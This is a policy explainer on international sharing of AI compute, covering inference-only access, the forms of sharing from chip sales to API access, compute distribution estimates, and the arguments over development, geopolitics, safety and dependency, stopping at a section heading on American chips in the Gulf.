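# International sharing of AI compute: inference access, training access and monitoring

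## What does it mean to share AI compute?

AI compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Most of it is in the United States, and a handful of companies own most of it. Sharing compute internationally means that a state or firm that controls capacity (the provider) lets a state, firm or institution in another country (the recipient) use it. Providers already do this by selling chips, running data centres abroad, renting out machines over the internet, and selling the outputs of models that they keep to themselves.

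A more recent proposal, inference-only access, adds the condition that the recipient may use the compute to run existing AI models but not to train new ones. The provider or an outside inspector checks that the recipient complies, and the provider can end access if it doesn't.

### Weights, training, inference and FLOP

A model's weights are the learned numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine what the model does with an input. Training is any computation that changes the weights. It includes pre-training on huge bodies of text, fine-tuning on smaller and more specific data, and reinforcement learning, where a developer scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. Inference is running the model with its weights fixed to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answer to a question. Most of the difficulties with inference-only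 access arise because the same chips can do both training and inference.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Analysts measure computation in FLOP and speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Because chips differ widely, analysts often count them in "H100-equivalents", after an Nvidia data-centre chip that peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI work.

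The H100-equivalent is a crude unit, and probably cruder for inference than for training, because how fast a chip can serve a model also depends on its memory and its links to other chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public datasets on AI hardware, introduced a separate index for inference in November 2026. By that index, capacity for agentic inference (models working through long, many-step tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Figures in H100-equivalents are therefore a poor guide to how much inference a recipient could run on a given batch of chips.

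### Why compute is scarce

Most AI chips are either graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel, or circuits designed for AI from the start. A factory that can make the most advanced chips costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, so only a few companies run one, as Prospect's *Who cares where chips come from?* (2026) explains. Nvidia, whose chips account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, has no factory. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

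TSMC can't meet demand for AI chips. *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom* (Maruccia, early 2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive told investors its most advanced lines were producing a third of what customers wanted. TSMC had also reportedly refused requests for more production from Nvidia and Broadcom, which works with Google on its AI chips. Further advanced capacity in Japan and Arizona won't arrive before 2027. Memory and packaging (the step that joins processor and memory into one unit) are in short supply too, and eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) links those bottlenecks to the price of cloud computing, so the shortage also affects people who rent compute.

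Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Demand has grown even faster, and a single chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. If the world total grows 3.3-fold in a year, a recipient's fixed allotment of chips falls to about 30% of its original share. An agreement that promises a number of chips is therefore worth much less over time than one that promises a share of capacity.

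### Who has it

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, November 2025) urges mid-sized economies to pool their resources and build advanced AI together. It puts the United States at about 75% of global AI compute capacity, China at 15% and the European Union at 5%. These figures come from Epoch AI's tally of GPU clusters as of May 2025.

That tally must miss most of the world's chips. For October 2025, the chart in the Federal Reserve (2026) memo shows 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the rest of the G7. Those add up to about 1.4 million, less than a tenth of Stanford HAI's world total. The countries that the chart omits and some difference in dates can't account for a gap that large. The memo, which uses Epoch's data, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because coverage is limited and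 information about China's computing infrastructure is hard to get. The 75/15/5 split could still be about right, but only if the missing chips are distributed in much the same way as the known ones.

A newer estimate is based on tracking chips instead of buildings. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan, so customs records are a good way to trace them, according to a summary of the work by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. In October 2026, Epoch AI used such records to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself (*Geopolitics of AI*). That leaves about 18% for the rest of the world, including the European Union.

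The 10% and 15% estimates for China measure different things, so they don't show that its share fell. China's share is higher by a simple count of chips, at about 18% of the world's total, but many of its chips are weaker models. The American share of new compute seems to be rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that reproduces Epoch's yearly numbers, gives roughly 60 to 63% for each year from 2022 to 2024, then 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

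The figures above describe where chips are located, and ownership is distributed differently. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, and some of that compute is outside the United States. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, but that count excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of the country's total.

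A third matter is who uses the compute, which is the hardest to measure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location doesn't determine who uses it, because many customers reach these systems through the cloud. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that about a fifth of China's compute supply in November 2026 came from machines that Chinese firms used remotely in other countries. For compute good enough to train the most advanced models, it estimates a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100s. These estimates come from ChinaTalk's own model and deserve some caution; in April, ChinaTalk had put the overall share at more than a third. Still, firms evidently rent a good deal of compute across borders without moving any chips, and in November 2026 the US government extended its export controls to cover such rentals.

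### Five forms of sharing

Providers can share compute in at least five ways, and the main difference between them is how much the provider keeps in hand.

A provider keeps the least control over compute when it sells chips outright. The recipient installs them in its own data centre and runs whatever it likes. Before the sale, the provider (or its government) can set the price, the quantity and the conditions of a licence. Afterwards, its only leverage is the recipient's need for spare parts, software updates and the next generation of chips.

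Alternatively, a foreign operator can build and run a data centre in the recipient country. The operator decides who may log in. The host government has authority over the land, the power supply and the site's security staff. It could in principle seize the building, but it might then lack the credentials to use the chips. Either side can stop the machines fairly easily, but running them against the other's will is harder.

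Customers can rent machines that stay with the provider and may be in any country, an arrangement the cloud industry calls infrastructure as a service. The customer uses the machines directly over a network and chooses the software, including which model to run and whether to train one. The provider knows who pays and how many machines they use, but not necessarily what the machines are computing.

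On a managed platform, the provider chooses the software. It installs and operates a set of models, and the customer picks one and sends it data. Some platforms also let customers fine-tune one of these models or bring their own, but the provider's software runs the job in either case.

API access is narrower still. The customer sends inputs to a model through the provider's interface and receives outputs, without holding the weights or controlling a chip. The provider can filter inputs and outputs, slow the service, or close the account.

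| Form | Who holds the chips | Who holds the weights | Could the recipient train? | How fast can the provider withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold outright | Recipient | Recipient | Yes | It can't recall the chips; an end to sales and support takes effect over months or years |
| Foreign operator in the recipient's country | Operator, under the host state's jurisdiction | Operator or its customers, depending on the service | Only as far as the operator allows | Hours to days, if the host state doesn't intervene |
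| Rented machines | Provider | Recipient, on the provider's machines | Yes, unless the provider adds controls | Minutes to hours, though the recipient may have copies of its weights elsewhere |
| Managed platform | Provider | Usually the provider | Fine-tuning only, where the platform offers it | Minutes |
| API access | Provider | Provider | No, apart from any fine-tuning service the provider sells | Minutes |

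The times in the last column are rough estimates of what is technically possible. A contract may require weeks of notice, and a government may need even longer to decide.

The foreign-operator row fits the ordering least well. It specifies where the chips are and who runs them, but not what the operator sells, and an operator could rent out bare machines or offer only an API. Knowing that a data centre is in the recipient's country therefore leaves it largely unclear what the recipient can do there.

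Losing access also does more harm under some forms of sharing than others. A recipient that loses its rented machines can take its weights to another provider, if one will accept it. A recipient that loses API access has no weights to take and must rebuild its services around a different model. This makes an API attractive to a cautious provider. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the United States might offer other countries, Justen (2024) observes that an American provider that shares API access instead of weights could cut off the model at any time. He adds in a footnote that benefits that are easy to revoke need more credibility, since the other side has to believe they will last.

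Abecassis and colleagues view the same feature much less favorably from the recipient's side. They classify imported closed models as vulnerable to denial of service. They think a multinational project could begin with rented compute, but that relying on it creates substantial vulnerabilities over time, because a foreign provider might cut off access in a crisis or tamper with what runs on its machines.

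### Where the inference-only proposal comes from

The idea of sharing compute for inference alone appears in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 17 August 2024 under the username michel. The essay's contact address gives the surname Justen, and Dennis, Manning and Clare (2025) thank a Michel Justen for his help with *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a later report on the same subject. Justen did the research for the essay during an AI governance fellowship at Pivotal Research, according to its acknowledgements.

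Justen examines what the US government could trade for other states' cooperation. It might offer some of the gains from advanced AI to countries that join a coalition on safe development, or to rivals that agree to stop certain high-risk work. He distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power between the two sides roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which shifts it towards the recipient, though he admits that the line is blurry. He lists nine ways a provider could share AI technology without giving up its lead, such as offering an older generation of model or limiting how many copies run at once.

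Compute is one of the nine. Justen warns that sharing it with states that want to build stronger models than America's could undermine the American lead. But he writes that monitored access that permits only the use of existing models "could be realistic for US actors to share". He also mentions a looser variant, in which future hardware-enabled mechanisms (functions built into a chip or its firmware that report on or limit its use) would permit some training, such as training below a compute threshold or without certain kinds of data.

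He doesn't explain how a provider would stop a recipient from training, or how anyone would check. The closest he comes is saying elsewhere in the essay that hardware-enabled governance will probably be crucial to any agreement that depends on whether a party is training certain kinds of advanced AI.

Inference-only compute is also hard to classify. *Ways Forward for Global AI Benefit Sharing* divides the options into sharing the resources for AI development, sharing access to advanced AI, and sharing money. Chips are a resource for development, but a ban on training rules out most development and leaves something closer to access. The ban adds nothing to an API without a fine-tuning service, which already limits users to inference. It matters for machines that the recipient rents or hosts. On those, the recipient could choose its own model, such as one with openly published weights or one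 it had trained elsewhere, and run it on data that it would rather not send through someone else's interface.

How much of a country's need inference access would meet depends on what the country wants. Abecassis and colleagues note that the cost of inference rises with the number of users in each country, while training requires large, concentrated spending regardless of the number of users. A recipient that mainly wants AI in its hospitals and tax offices could get most of what it needs from inference. Abecassis and colleagues want recipients to have more than inference access. In their view, states that can neither develop frontier models nor get the hardware to train them must choose between depending on foreign systems and falling behind, and inference access alone would leave them dependent.

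## What are the arguments for and against sharing compute?

People want to share compute for different reasons, which call for different arrangements. An API would suit a health ministry that needs cheap translation of patient leaflets, but a government that wants its own AI industry would have more use for a training cluster. In a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dennis and colleagues sort the motives into three groups: economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the geopolitical aims of the states that lead in AI.

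They also set out five objections. Sharing may be redundant, because markets would provide access anyway. It may be intractable, because those who would have to pay for it gain too little. It may raise risks, conflict with the leading states' other goals, or become a means of coercion. All five objections also apply to sharing money or model access, but some are stronger for compute. A recipient can use compute to train, fine-tune or run models, so it is more useful to them but also more worrying to share.

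### Growth in poorer countries

The economic growth argument for sharing compute depends on the assumptions that AI will raise productivity substantially, that poorer countries will miss most of the gains unless someone intervenes, and that a shortage of compute is part of the reason they would miss out.

Economists disagree about the size of the gains. Dennis and colleagues cite some who expect a modest effect and others who want governments to plan for automation that transforms growth within a decade. The need is clearer, since nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty and, at the current rate of improvement, 590 million still will in 2030. AI could also make poorer countries worse off, because many compete on cheap labour and AI could do some of the same work for less. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes controlled flows of compute, algorithms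 and data across borders so that developing countries can catch up. Its precedent is the technology-transfer provisions in the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property.

It's less clear that these countries would miss out on the gains, because software spreads more easily than physical technology. By early 2025, people in over 150 countries had downloaded open models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times, and the price of API access had been falling for years. If almost anyone can cheaply use a model close to the best, a scheme to share the benefits of AI adds very little.

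What counts as "very little" depends on the buyer's income, though. In an example from Dennis and colleagues, sending a leading model a million tokens (word fragments) a month and receiving a million back cost about $18 at the prices of the time. That was about 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. A standard ChatGPT subscription, at $20 a month, came to at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. Prices per token have kept falling, but models that work through long tasks on their own use far more tokens than a chat does.

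Free models don't remove the need for shared compute, because running them still takes compute. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), recommends public-interest compute for fine-tuning and inference. In a foreword, the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, notes that a model can have an open licence and still be out of reach for most people, because the data, machines and expertise needed to run it are elsewhere. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) points to another possible gap, which is that private firms may restrict access to their models to stop competitors from imitating them, and so rule out uses with large social benefits.

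The market objection looks strong for light use but weak for heavy use. Someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day probably doesn't need a treaty. A hospital network that wants to run a large model on its own patient records must bid to buy or rent chips in a shortage, against some of the richest companies in the world.

### Would the chips stand idle?

A country that can't buy enough compute may still need other things more. At a session of India's AI summit in February 2026, Martin Tisné, founder of the organisation Current AI, warned of "white elephant" data centres that stand underused because the country lacks suitable data, models or skills (Digital Watch, *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*, 2026). Vilas Dhar, who heads a philanthropic foundation, asked at the same session whether developing countries should pay for compute before supplying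 their people with energy.

A large gift of compute is of little use without electricity, networks, data and skilled people, a case of what Dennis and colleagues call resource interdependence. The gap in infrastructure is wide, with only 37% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa online in 2023 and roughly a third of the world's population lacking reliable internet access.

At the same session, Shikoh Gitau, a technology entrepreneur, estimated that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year and has access to about 5% of that. About 285 GPUs running continuously would supply all 2.5 million hours. India's public programme alone aims for more than 38,000 GPUs. Gitau's estimate can hardly include everyday chatbot use by over a billion people, and it probably covers a narrow group of developers and researchers. But if it is anywhere near right for that group, a provider could meet their needs many times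 over at trivial cost.

Her other index, which measures how ready each country is for AI investment, partly supports Tisné's argument. Nigeria ranked first in Africa for compute demand because it has many internet users and strong online commerce, but it had problems with its power supply and institutions.

Remote access gets around some of this. If the machines stay where electricity is plentiful, the recipient needs only a network connection. When one user stops, another can take over the hardware. Dennis and colleagues make a similar case for subsidising cloud services, which spare the recipient a large investment that it couldn't easily sell. Shaun Seow, of the Philanthropy Asia Alliance, objected at the summit that delays of 50 to 100 milliseconds make sharing compute impractical for countries as far apart as India and Indonesia. Such delays may matter for some real-time services, but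 a user who waits several seconds for a model's answer won't notice another tenth of a second. Seow also mentioned national rules that require data to stay in the country, which are a more serious obstacle.

A shortage of skills limits any arrangement, though running an existing model takes fewer skills than training a new one. The white-elephant objection therefore applies mostly to shipping large numbers of chips to places that aren't ready for them, and much less to providing remote access to compute in amounts that grow with use.

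### Allies and customers

Providers also have selfish reasons to share. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that whichever country deploys the most compute worldwide will have leverage over the rules for its use. CNAS wants the United States to keep frontier training at home and in its closest allies, and to offer "subfrontier" compute to partners elsewhere. Partners would then have less reason to build frontier data centres of their own or to turn to China.

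The alternative is to withhold chips, which CNAS thinks has drawbacks that grow over time, because strict controls alienate friendly countries and encourage them to look for suppliers outside American control. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that excessive control would shut American companies out of large foreign markets and hurt the trade balance, and could slow AI development. It favours sorting countries into tiers, with better terms for partners such as India, Israel and Poland. It also favours a harder line on smuggling to China and using chips as leverage in deals with states that lean towards neither side.

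This argument assumes that a country refused compute by Washington could get it from Beijing. It is doubtful that China could supply large numbers of the most advanced chips today, since estimates put its share of the world's AI compute at only 10 to 15% and it relies heavily on smuggled and rented American hardware. CNAS seems aware of this, since it says only that Chinese investment "could eventually" produce a rival supply chain. The counterargument is that partnerships take years to form and are hard to undo, so a provider that waits until its competitor can supply compute will be too late. Meanwhile, China can offer other things, including models, data centres and aid. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative lists "shared benefits" as one of three principles.

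Dennis and colleagues report that the US export credit agency approved nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI. A separate American partnership pledged $100 million for access and training in developing countries. Both sums are very small compared with the cost of a single large data centre.

Recipients may not welcome great powers competing to supply them. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, compare AI benefit-sharing to foreign aid as a form of great-power rivalry, but with fewer middle powers able to offer an alternative. They expect it to push poorer countries into choosing between American and Chinese suppliers, and to strengthen both suppliers. A provider motivated by competition will also tend to favour countries that are rich or strategically placed. CNAS picks six countries, none of them among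 the world's poorest: the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Brazil, India, Australia and the United Kingdom.

### Compute in exchange for safety

A provider could also ask for commitments instead of loyalty or money. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), by a former OpenAI employee, proposes that the United States and its democratic allies lead a coalition whose members make three commitments. The title comes from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which laid the groundwork for the international rules on peaceful nuclear energy.

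Members would regulate frontier AI at home to common standards aimed only at risks of global catastrophe, and models without dangerous capabilities would fall outside the agreement. They would monitor the largest compute providers to find out who might be developing dangerous systems. The members that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South. All members would keep dangerous systems from non-members through export controls on chips and cloud computing, and through cybersecurity rules to prevent theft of model weights.

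Each commitment supports the others. The shared benefits compensate members for the burden of safety rules, and export controls stop an outsider from attracting developers with laxer rules. The coalition can enforce these commitments because the United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value in the chip supply chain, so a state expelled from the coalition would lose access to the best hardware. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) likewise combines redistribution and technology transfer with non-proliferation, on the principle that access should come with safety conditions.

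In July 2024, a month before *Sharing the AI Windfall* appeared, O'Keefe suggested letting recipients choose among several kinds of benefit, including subsidised access to models, help with adapting them, cash, and "dedicated inference capacity". He didn't say whether anyone would prevent recipients from using that capacity for training.

He acknowledges that the bargain could fail, since a recipient might accept compute and weights, leave the agreement, and keep both. The benefits have to be generous enough to attract members but give no lasting advantage to a member that defects. Compute that stays on the provider's premises meets this requirement much better than chips held by the recipient, because a defector can't take it with them.

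The nuclear precedent is partly discouraging, because Atoms for Peace may have contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons, as *Sharing the AI Windfall* notes. O'Keefe concedes that AI chips have far more harmless uses than enriched uranium, so a state denied chips loses much more than one denied uranium. That makes the threat of exclusion stronger but harder to justify. He also concedes that nobody yet knows whether states can verify such an agreement at a cost they would accept, and that governments may enforce it less strictly against their national champions or exempt their own military projects.

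### When does sharing slow a race?

A bargain over safety also has to discourage states from racing to build dangerous systems. Whether it does depends on what the provider hands over. Suppose that a state which lags behind can either race or accept the provider's offer. Let *p* be its chance of winning the race, *V* the value of winning, *c* the cost of racing, *S* the value of the shared benefits, and *q* the chance that the provider keeps its promise. If losing is worth nothing, the state will race when

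*pV* − *c* > *qS*.

This sketch is simple, but it distinguishes the ways of sharing. Money and finished AI services raise *S*, which makes racing less attractive. Help with building better models raises both *S* and *p*, so it could make racing either more or less attractive. Dennis and colleagues cite formal models of AI competition in which sharing technology narrows the gap and leads a laggard to join a race it would otherwise have avoided. Inference-only compute is meant to raise *S* without changing *p*, but it works only to the extent that running models doesn't help the recipient build new ones.

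The leader may not keep its promise to share. Rich countries have a poor record on aid: in 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7% of national income. If a laggard puts *q*, the chance that the promise is kept, at one in five, it will value an offer at a fifth of its face value. Justen lists ways to raise *q*, such as formal treaties, small reversible steps, and valuable assets held in escrow. He worries that none of them would work near the end of an AI race, when the leader might become powerful enough to break any promise without consequences.

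He also points out that if the United States rewards other states for slowing down their AI programmes, some may start or speed up programmes first so that they have more to give up and can ask for more in return.

### Does a large allotment of compute share power?

A provider may have to share power as well as benefits to persuade a serious competitor to stop competing. *Sharing the AI Windfall* uses "power-sharing" to mean sharing that lets the recipient gain strength relative to the provider. Aid, medical technology and monitored access to models would normally count as benefit-sharing. The paper's examples of power-sharing are the weights of a frontier model, offensive military technology, and a veto over important decisions on how to develop and deploy AI.

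He doubts that benefits alone would persuade China to give up the most advanced AI. China would have to trust the United States with a decisive technology and might get nothing in return. In his scenario, China might even attack American data centres if it saw no credible offer. Power-sharing therefore requires a large sacrifice from the provider, but some agreements may be impossible without it.

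Justen lists compute among the benefits but doesn't say how much would be too much. The 285 GPUs that would cover Gitau's estimate are about 0.002% of the world's AI compute and threaten nobody. But a shipment of 500,000 H100-equivalents would be about 3% of the world total, or between a fifth and a third of what China has. If the recipient owned those chips and could train on them, it would be hard to deny that this was power-sharing.

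A single large sale also shifts power only for a while, because its effect fades as the world's total compute grows. The shift lasts longer if the provider promises a fixed share of its capacity and keeps that promise.

Whether a recipient would keep its compute in a dispute matters at least as much as how much it receives. If it only rents the compute, it may lose access when relations with the provider turn bad, which is when it would want to resist the provider. By then, its hospitals, banks and ministries have come to rely on the service. This arrangement gives the provider more power even as it makes the recipient richer. Justen's two terms don't cover this case, since he defines power-sharing as a shift of power towards the recipient.

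Providing a large amount of compute shares power if the recipient holds the chips and is allowed to train models on them. If the provider keeps the chips and they run only existing models, the arrangement is closer to benefit-sharing, though the recipient could still use a very large amount of inference for military purposes.

### Misuse, cut corners and a smaller lead

Dennis and colleagues describe two ways sharing could make the world less safe. More people would be able to misuse AI, whether for surveillance, cyberattacks or biological weapons. More developers would also compete at the frontier, and each might cut its safety tests short for fear of losing customers to a less careful rival. Some of the harm would cross borders, and poorer countries would have the fewest resources to deal with it.

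*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that withholding compute to prevent misuse may only move the risk elsewhere. People who can't buy controlled chips can smuggle them, rent them through the cloud or use larger numbers of weaker ones. Free software now lets anyone run compressed versions of open models on consumer hardware, where no cloud provider can see what they do. When people use shared compute, another party can at least monitor them.

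This is a good reply when the misuse needs only a small model and a few machines, but it doesn't help much with large-scale misuse. A government that wanted to read all its citizens' messages with a capable model would need a great deal of compute, which a foreign provider could supply or refuse. So who receives the compute matters more as the amount shared grows.

Competition between developers is harder to assess because some see new developers as a risk, while advocates of self-determination want more countries to be able to build advanced AI. A new entrant that trains models for local languages and farming probably adds little pressure at the frontier, but one that aims to overtake the leaders may add a lot. To the extent that it can be enforced, a condition against training on shared compute removes the concern about new frontier developers, but it also stops the compute from helping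 more countries build advanced AI.

Compute is scarce, so sharing it also leaves less for the provider's own use. An American laboratory can't use a chip while it is serving a foreign ministry of health. Dennis and colleagues note that moving resources away from leading developers might slow progress at the frontier and delay medical and scientific advances that would have reached poorer countries too. People who think AI is moving too fast for safety research would see this slowdown as a benefit.

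How much a country gives up by sharing compute depends on what limits its own supply. If chips are the bottleneck, each one sent abroad leaves one fewer at home. But CNAS reports that American companies also struggle to get enough electricity, and it sees data centres in close allies such as Australia and the United Kingdom as one way around that. A chip that can't be powered in the United States is more useful in one of those countries. CNAS also warns that countries with plenty of energy, money and regulatory freedom could build data centres large enough to overtake the United States, and it wants safeguards to prevent the Gulf states from doing so.

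### Self-determination and dependency

The poorest countries are far from overtaking anyone, and many of their governments worry about being governed by foreign technology. Dennis and colleagues define technological self-determination as a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and needs, without undue control from outside. Those who support sharing compute for the sake of self-determination argue that skill with AI will be a large part of national power, that very few countries have it, and that the rest will come to depend on systems they can't shape. Shared compute, they argue, would let these countries build some of their own systems.

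Imported AI systems fit some countries badly, partly because leading models work best in English. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), whose title refers roughly to the Global South, describes countries that have to adopt systems designed for other societies and trained on Western data. It adds that investment and influence reinforce each other, since the countries that build AI also set its technical and ethical standards. Saurabh Garg, the Indian official who chaired the summit's working group on sharing AI resources, said most countries had told the group they wanted agency in AI as well as access to it.

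Researchers sometimes divide the world into a "Compute North" with chips suited to training, a "Compute South" with chips suited to inference, and a "Compute Desert" with neither (*The Open-Weight Paradox*). *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) instead uses "Compute North" for countries with priority access to chips and "Compute South" for countries that have to rent from them. Under the three-way division, inference-only access would move a country from the desert to the south and keep it there. That would be a real improvement for a country in the desert, but a country already in the south would only get more of the kind of compute it has.

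The main objection is that sharing may create the dependency it is meant to remedy. Dennis and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A leading state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. It could also offer generous terms at first, wait until the recipient's economy relies on the service, and then threaten to withdraw it. Even safety rules made in good faith can be coercive, because monitoring limits what recipients may do with the compute. Dennis and colleagues give a ban on developing competing models as an example of a harmful condition, and a ban on all training would be stricter still.

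*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that businesses using certain frontier models through the major cloud platforms all lost access at the same time when export controls took effect. The legal duty lay with the company that supplied the models, so a customer's choice of platform made no difference. Trusted partners then received exemptions case by case in June 2026. According to the paper, restoring access selectively makes it a tool for rewarding partners' alignment, while attackers keep capabilities close to the frontier regardless of the rules.

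The record of other international arrangements gives recipients of compute little reassurance. Wiaterek and Snoeij note that in global health, poorer countries supply genetic material for research but usually don't get a fair share of the resulting products. They make a similar point about outer space, which the United Nations hoped would benefit everyone. Dennis and colleagues cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as another example. States without nuclear weapons accepted its restrictions for the sake of common security, but the lasting inequality between them and the nuclear powers has become more contentious over time.

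A country that refuses shared compute still depends on foreign providers. Its people and companies will go on using foreign models through foreign APIs, which a provider can cut off even more easily than shared compute. A recipient that runs open models on machines rented from two or three providers in different countries is in a much better position than one that signs an exclusive contract with a single company, because it can change suppliers and keep its models.

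*Sovereign AI* (2025) models a country's AI sovereignty as a function of four pillars, one of which is compute infrastructure, and adds a variable for openness that runs from 0 (complete isolation) to 1 (full integration). Openness brings scale, talent and ideas from abroad, but it also exposes the country to others' decisions. On this view, a planner should increase openness until the added exposure would outweigh the added gains, and the right level will differ between India and a country with few engineers and no data centres.

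Better terms would strengthen the case for openness. *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026), a paper addressed to the G7 governments, calls for enforceable guarantees of safe and durable access to compute, data, models and platforms. Such guarantees would answer much of the objection that sharing creates dependency, provided that somebody could enforce them against a G7 government. A discussion that Duke Deep Tech, a university programme, helped to organise reached a similar conclusion, that shared compute protects a country's agency only if transparent and legitimate institutions govern it.

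### Pool the training, keep inference at home

Mid-sized economies might avoid choosing between dependence and isolation by sharing compute with each other. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that they should train models jointly and run them separately. The post, which represents its authors' views and not the OECD's, builds on *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, the memo by Martinet, Abecassis and colleagues.

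The argument for sharing training but not inference is that a model needs to be trained only once, however many countries use it, while each use requires additional inference compute. If a training project costs *F* and *N* countries split the bill equally, each pays *F*/*N* for the model, plus the cost of its own use. Ten countries sharing a $2 billion project would each pay $200 million for the model. Pooling inference yields no comparable saving, and a country that runs the model within its own borders keeps control of its sensitive applications.

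So the post recommends nearly the reverse of inference-only sharing, with countries pooling training and each providing its own inference. Inference-only access suits a leader that wants to stay ahead of the recipient, while pooling suits partners that are all behind and don't much mind if the others catch up too.

According to the post, the resources for a joint project exist. The European Union has committed over €20 billion to AI computing and plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who were born in those countries but now work in California, so it is a better guide to whom a joint project might attract than to whom it could count on. The post's precedents are CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and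 Airbus, which broke American dominance in aircraft.

The book analogy understates the plan's cost. A book remains readable for centuries, but a frontier model is out of date within a year or so, and the partners would have to pay more to train the next one. CNAS notes that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. A consortium that stayed two years behind the leaders would therefore need about an eighth of the leaders' compute. That saving makes the approach attractive for providing good public services, but it would offer much less security to a government that fears falling behind in cyber defence or weapons research.

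The partners would also depend on foreign chips. They would buy most of them from Nvidia, which has them made by TSMC, and the United States could restrict the sale. They would still be better off than a country that only rents compute, because nobody can easily switch off chips that a country already owns. Export controls would slow work on the consortium's next model, but the partners could keep using the models they had already trained.

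### Who fears whom

Much of the disagreement over sharing compute is about which actors are dangerous. CNAS fears China above all and, to a lesser extent, partners that grow too powerful. It trusts the United States and its closest allies to hold frontier compute, so it sees subfrontier compute for everyone else as a sensible compromise.

O'Keefe fears catastrophe from any source, including American companies, so he wants regulation at home as well as controls abroad. He acknowledges that his plan works best if private companies control most frontier AI and governments regulate it in good faith. Justen hopes that a secure American lead would leave time for safety work, but he admits that it might instead encourage the United States to race ahead. The countries that helped protect its lead would then have contributed to the problem.

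Supporters of pooling compute distrust the US and Chinese governments, as well as laboratories that answer to shareholders. They instead trust a group of governments to agree on budgets, sites and safety rules, and then to refrain from using a powerful joint model against each other. Advocates of development fear exclusion more than proliferation. They have to trust either that providers will keep their promises or that an international body can make them do so.

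Inference-only access requires more trust from the recipient than from the provider. The provider doesn't trust the recipient with training, so it monitors the machines and keeps the power to switch them off. The recipient has to trust the provider not to abuse either power. A large recipient can offset this with its own leverage. Wiaterek and Snoeij mention India, which was OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025 and could demand better terms or retaliate if it lost access. A country like Malawi has no such leverage, so its only protection would be an agreement that others were willing to enforce on its behalf.

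## Who shares compute across borders now, and under which rules?

Most compute is shared across borders under commercial contracts, and most of those contracts let the customer train models. Some governments also pool machines or sponsor deals. The United States decides who may buy the best chips and, since November 2026, who may rent large numbers of them outside America.

US export rules apply outside the United States because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. The claim covers nearly everything Nvidia sells, including chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan and one Asian company resells to another.

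### Europe's pooled supercomputers

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which the European Union set up in 2018, buys supercomputers with money from the EU and more than thirty participating countries. Its largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips. EuroHPC controls half the capacity of LUMI, in Finland, and the countries that paid for the rest divide it in proportion to what they put in.

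A national computing centre usually runs the machine. Researchers apply for time on it, and small companies can get free time through a network of centres called AI Factories. The standard grants for companies have been 5,000 or 50,000 GPU-hours, with more for large projects. A 50,000-hour grant would keep about 70 GPUs busy for a month. Withdrawal of access is rarely an issue because each grant runs out by itself.

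EuroHPC wants its users to train models. It allocates a fixed number of hours, which suits training better than inference because a training run ends, while a service such as hospital transcription has to work every day. So the biggest public scheme for sharing compute between states is close to the opposite of inference-only access. It works without much policing, probably because the members already share courts, a budget and a good deal of trust.

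### American chips in the Gulf

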